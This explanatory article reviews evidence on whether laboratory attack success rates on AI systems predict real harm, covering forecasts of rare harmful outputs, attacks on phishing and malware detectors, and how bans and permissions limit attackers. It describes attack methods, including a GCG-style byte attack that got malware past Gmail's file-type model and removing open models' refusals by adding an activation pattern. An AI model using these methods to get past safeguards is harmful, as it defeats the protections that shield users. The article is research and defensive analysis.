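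Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's false alarms. If a judge mistakes one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. False alarms at that rate could in principle explain much of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, but they were probably much rarer, at least for Olmo-3-7B, where the same judge flagged a harmful answer to only 17.9% of requests.

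### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A chatbot may receive billions of requests, while a test might include a few thousand. The simplest forecast, used in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests. A failure rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 failures in a billion requests. This calculation assumes independent requests under fixed conditions, and the paper doesn't offer it as a model of attackers. At that rate, a test of a few thousand requests would probably find no failures, leaving the developer without a useful rate to multiply.

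In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model refused when they tried it. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises fairly regularly as the number of prompts grows.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of 1 in 10^8 of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10^4. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of 1 in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of 1 in 10. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of change from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

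They tried this on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives a developer false confidence.

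These were favourable conditions. A language model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from the same instruction, so the test prompts closely resembled those in the simulated deployment. For most of the work, the researchers also measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes far more computing. They assumed attackers would not adapt, but acknowledged that real ones might.

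The method did worse on messages from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to chatbot prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, their forecast from 250 prompts for the riskiest of 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

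Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a forecast can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. The riskiest prompts in the test then come from a different group than the riskiest prompts in deployment, so extending the trend from the test won't predict deployment risk. Attackers look for this kind of unusual input. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its risks follow a more predictable pattern. On held-out toxic prompts for one small model, this typically cut the squared forecast error to about a third, which still left substantial errors.

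Even an innocent change of wording can make a model much more likely to answer a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a refusal.

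They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and both contained different wordings of the same requests. Predicting the results of a billion real prompts from a few thousand test prompts is much harder.

### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based attacks in a public database of AI incidents. They also asked a security company for data from its deployed phishing detector. According to conference slides by Apruzzese, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, and human experts had to review them. The researchers examined pages from this group by hand to find out why they were difficult.

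This was a good place to look for evasive pages, but it could miss the most successful ones. An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a page until the detector confidently classified it as harmless, and then no expert would have a reason to review it. The lack of evidence for sophisticated attacks therefore applies more to attacks that nearly worked than to those that worked completely.

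Simple attacks do get past phishing detectors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, cites both academic tests and analyses of real phishing pages as evidence that attackers can evade these detectors. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises a 2023 talk in which two researchers who worked on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* described 11 evasion tactics that phishers were using.

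Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE:

| Target | What happened | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers found text that made malware look harmless | A robust model was one of the only workable remedies |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy from information in email headers and used it to evade the filter | Other parts of the detection system still worked |
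| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Better identity checks could have prevented much of the fraud |
| Face recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its data and code | The first failure was in ordinary security |
| Translation service | Academics copied its performance on one pair of languages | Copying every pair would take more work than building a new service |
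| Face recognition camera | A printed pattern on a hat hid the wearer's identity | The pattern would attract attention |
| Voice login | A sound played during speech let the wrong person in | The attack needed a known room and a fixed distance from the microphone |
| Google search | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | No remedy seemed necessary |

Only the tax-office case involved a reported theft of money, and the thieves seem to have succeeded by imitating real people rather than by calculating small changes to an image. The review supports the view that laboratory attacks based on such changes had caused little visible harm by 2023.

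This evidence is much weaker for chatbots. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting racist messages. The same rule would exclude a jailbreak that someone wrote by hand. Neither their review nor the phishing study measured how often prompt injection succeeds outside the laboratory.

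Earlier laboratory research on a different kind of product, spam filters, gave some warning of the Cylance weakness. In 2005, researchers described how spammers could get past filters by adding words that usually appear in legitimate email. Raff and colleagues call the Cylance attack, published in 2019, a rediscovery of this method. However, Cylance couldn't have used the original success rates to predict how often criminals would try such an attack.

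### An attack that worked on Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, written mostly by researchers at Google, is the clearest example of a laboratory method working on a large deployed system. It attacks Magika, a model that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, a scanner designed for another type of file may fail to recognise the malware inside it.

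Google had published the same Magika weights that Gmail was using, so an attacker could practise on an exact copy. The researchers adapted GCG to find bytes they could change without damaging the file. By changing at most 13 bytes, the attack fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file types.

That figure covers only one component, and getting malware through the whole system took more work. Gmail immediately blocks files with names ending in .exe and seems to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika, so the researchers removed the file extension. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and altered it to get past an older file-type check. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

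The file still opened correctly on a common version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the missing ending. The demonstration shows that Gmail's other safeguards did not make the laboratory weakness harmless. It doesn't give a success rate for the complete attack, because it was a single demonstration by experts who had Google's permission.

Google's first option was to train a new version of Magika and keep its weights private. When the researchers developed the attack on one version and tried it on another, changing 10 bytes succeeded only 35% of the time. But an attacker could restore most of the attack's effectiveness by training several substitute models and looking for changes that worked on all of them. Google eventually deployed a stronger defence, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

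The researchers aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that attackers would find it easier to go after something else. They didn't claim to have solved the problem. By that standard, a 20% attack success rate may be good enough for a file-type detector, but it would be alarming for a system where one successful attack could cause a disaster.

### From a working attack to harm

People attacking Gmail could practise privately because the model's weights were public. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot usually has to practise on the real service, where the operator can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

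Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The attacker succeeds before being banned about 17% of the time, compared with 63% for a tester who can make 100 attempts without risk of a ban. With 20 accounts, the attacker's chance rises to about 97%. Bans are much more useful if new accounts are hard to obtain, which is one reason Raff and colleagues suggest asking for a credit card at sign-up.

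Whether one success is enough depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who obtains dangerous instructions can save them and still use them after the weakness is repaired, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success over all the attempts the attacker can make. For a spammer, who needs thousands of messages to get through, the success rate per message matters more, as does the time the operator takes to notice and repair the weakness.

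The system's permissions also affect how much harm an attack can do. If an email assistant can only write summaries, a prompt injection might produce a false summary. If it can also send messages, the same injection might leak private correspondence. The developer can require the user to approve each message, which would stop the leak unless the user approves without checking. A laboratory test may count the injection as a success in all of these cases.

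These safeguards offer little protection once anyone can download a model's weights. The developer can't monitor what happens on someone else's computer, ban the user or fix copies already downloaded. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, either. To find rare failures efficiently, Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of open models without further training, by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity. If refusals are that easy to remove, a low attack success rate against the original model is weak evidence that the released model is safe.

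None of these studies compares laboratory success rates with incident rates across a range of deployed systems. Such a comparison would need to account for how many attacks each system faced and how many its other safeguards stopped. For example, a system's model might fail in 90% of laboratory attacks. If the system faces 100 real attacks a year and other safeguards stop 90, about nine will succeed. A second system's model might fail in only 5% of laboratory attacks, but if that system faces 10,000 real attacks a year with no other safeguards, about 500 will succeed. A study that counted only incidents would rank the two models in the opposite order from the laboratory test.
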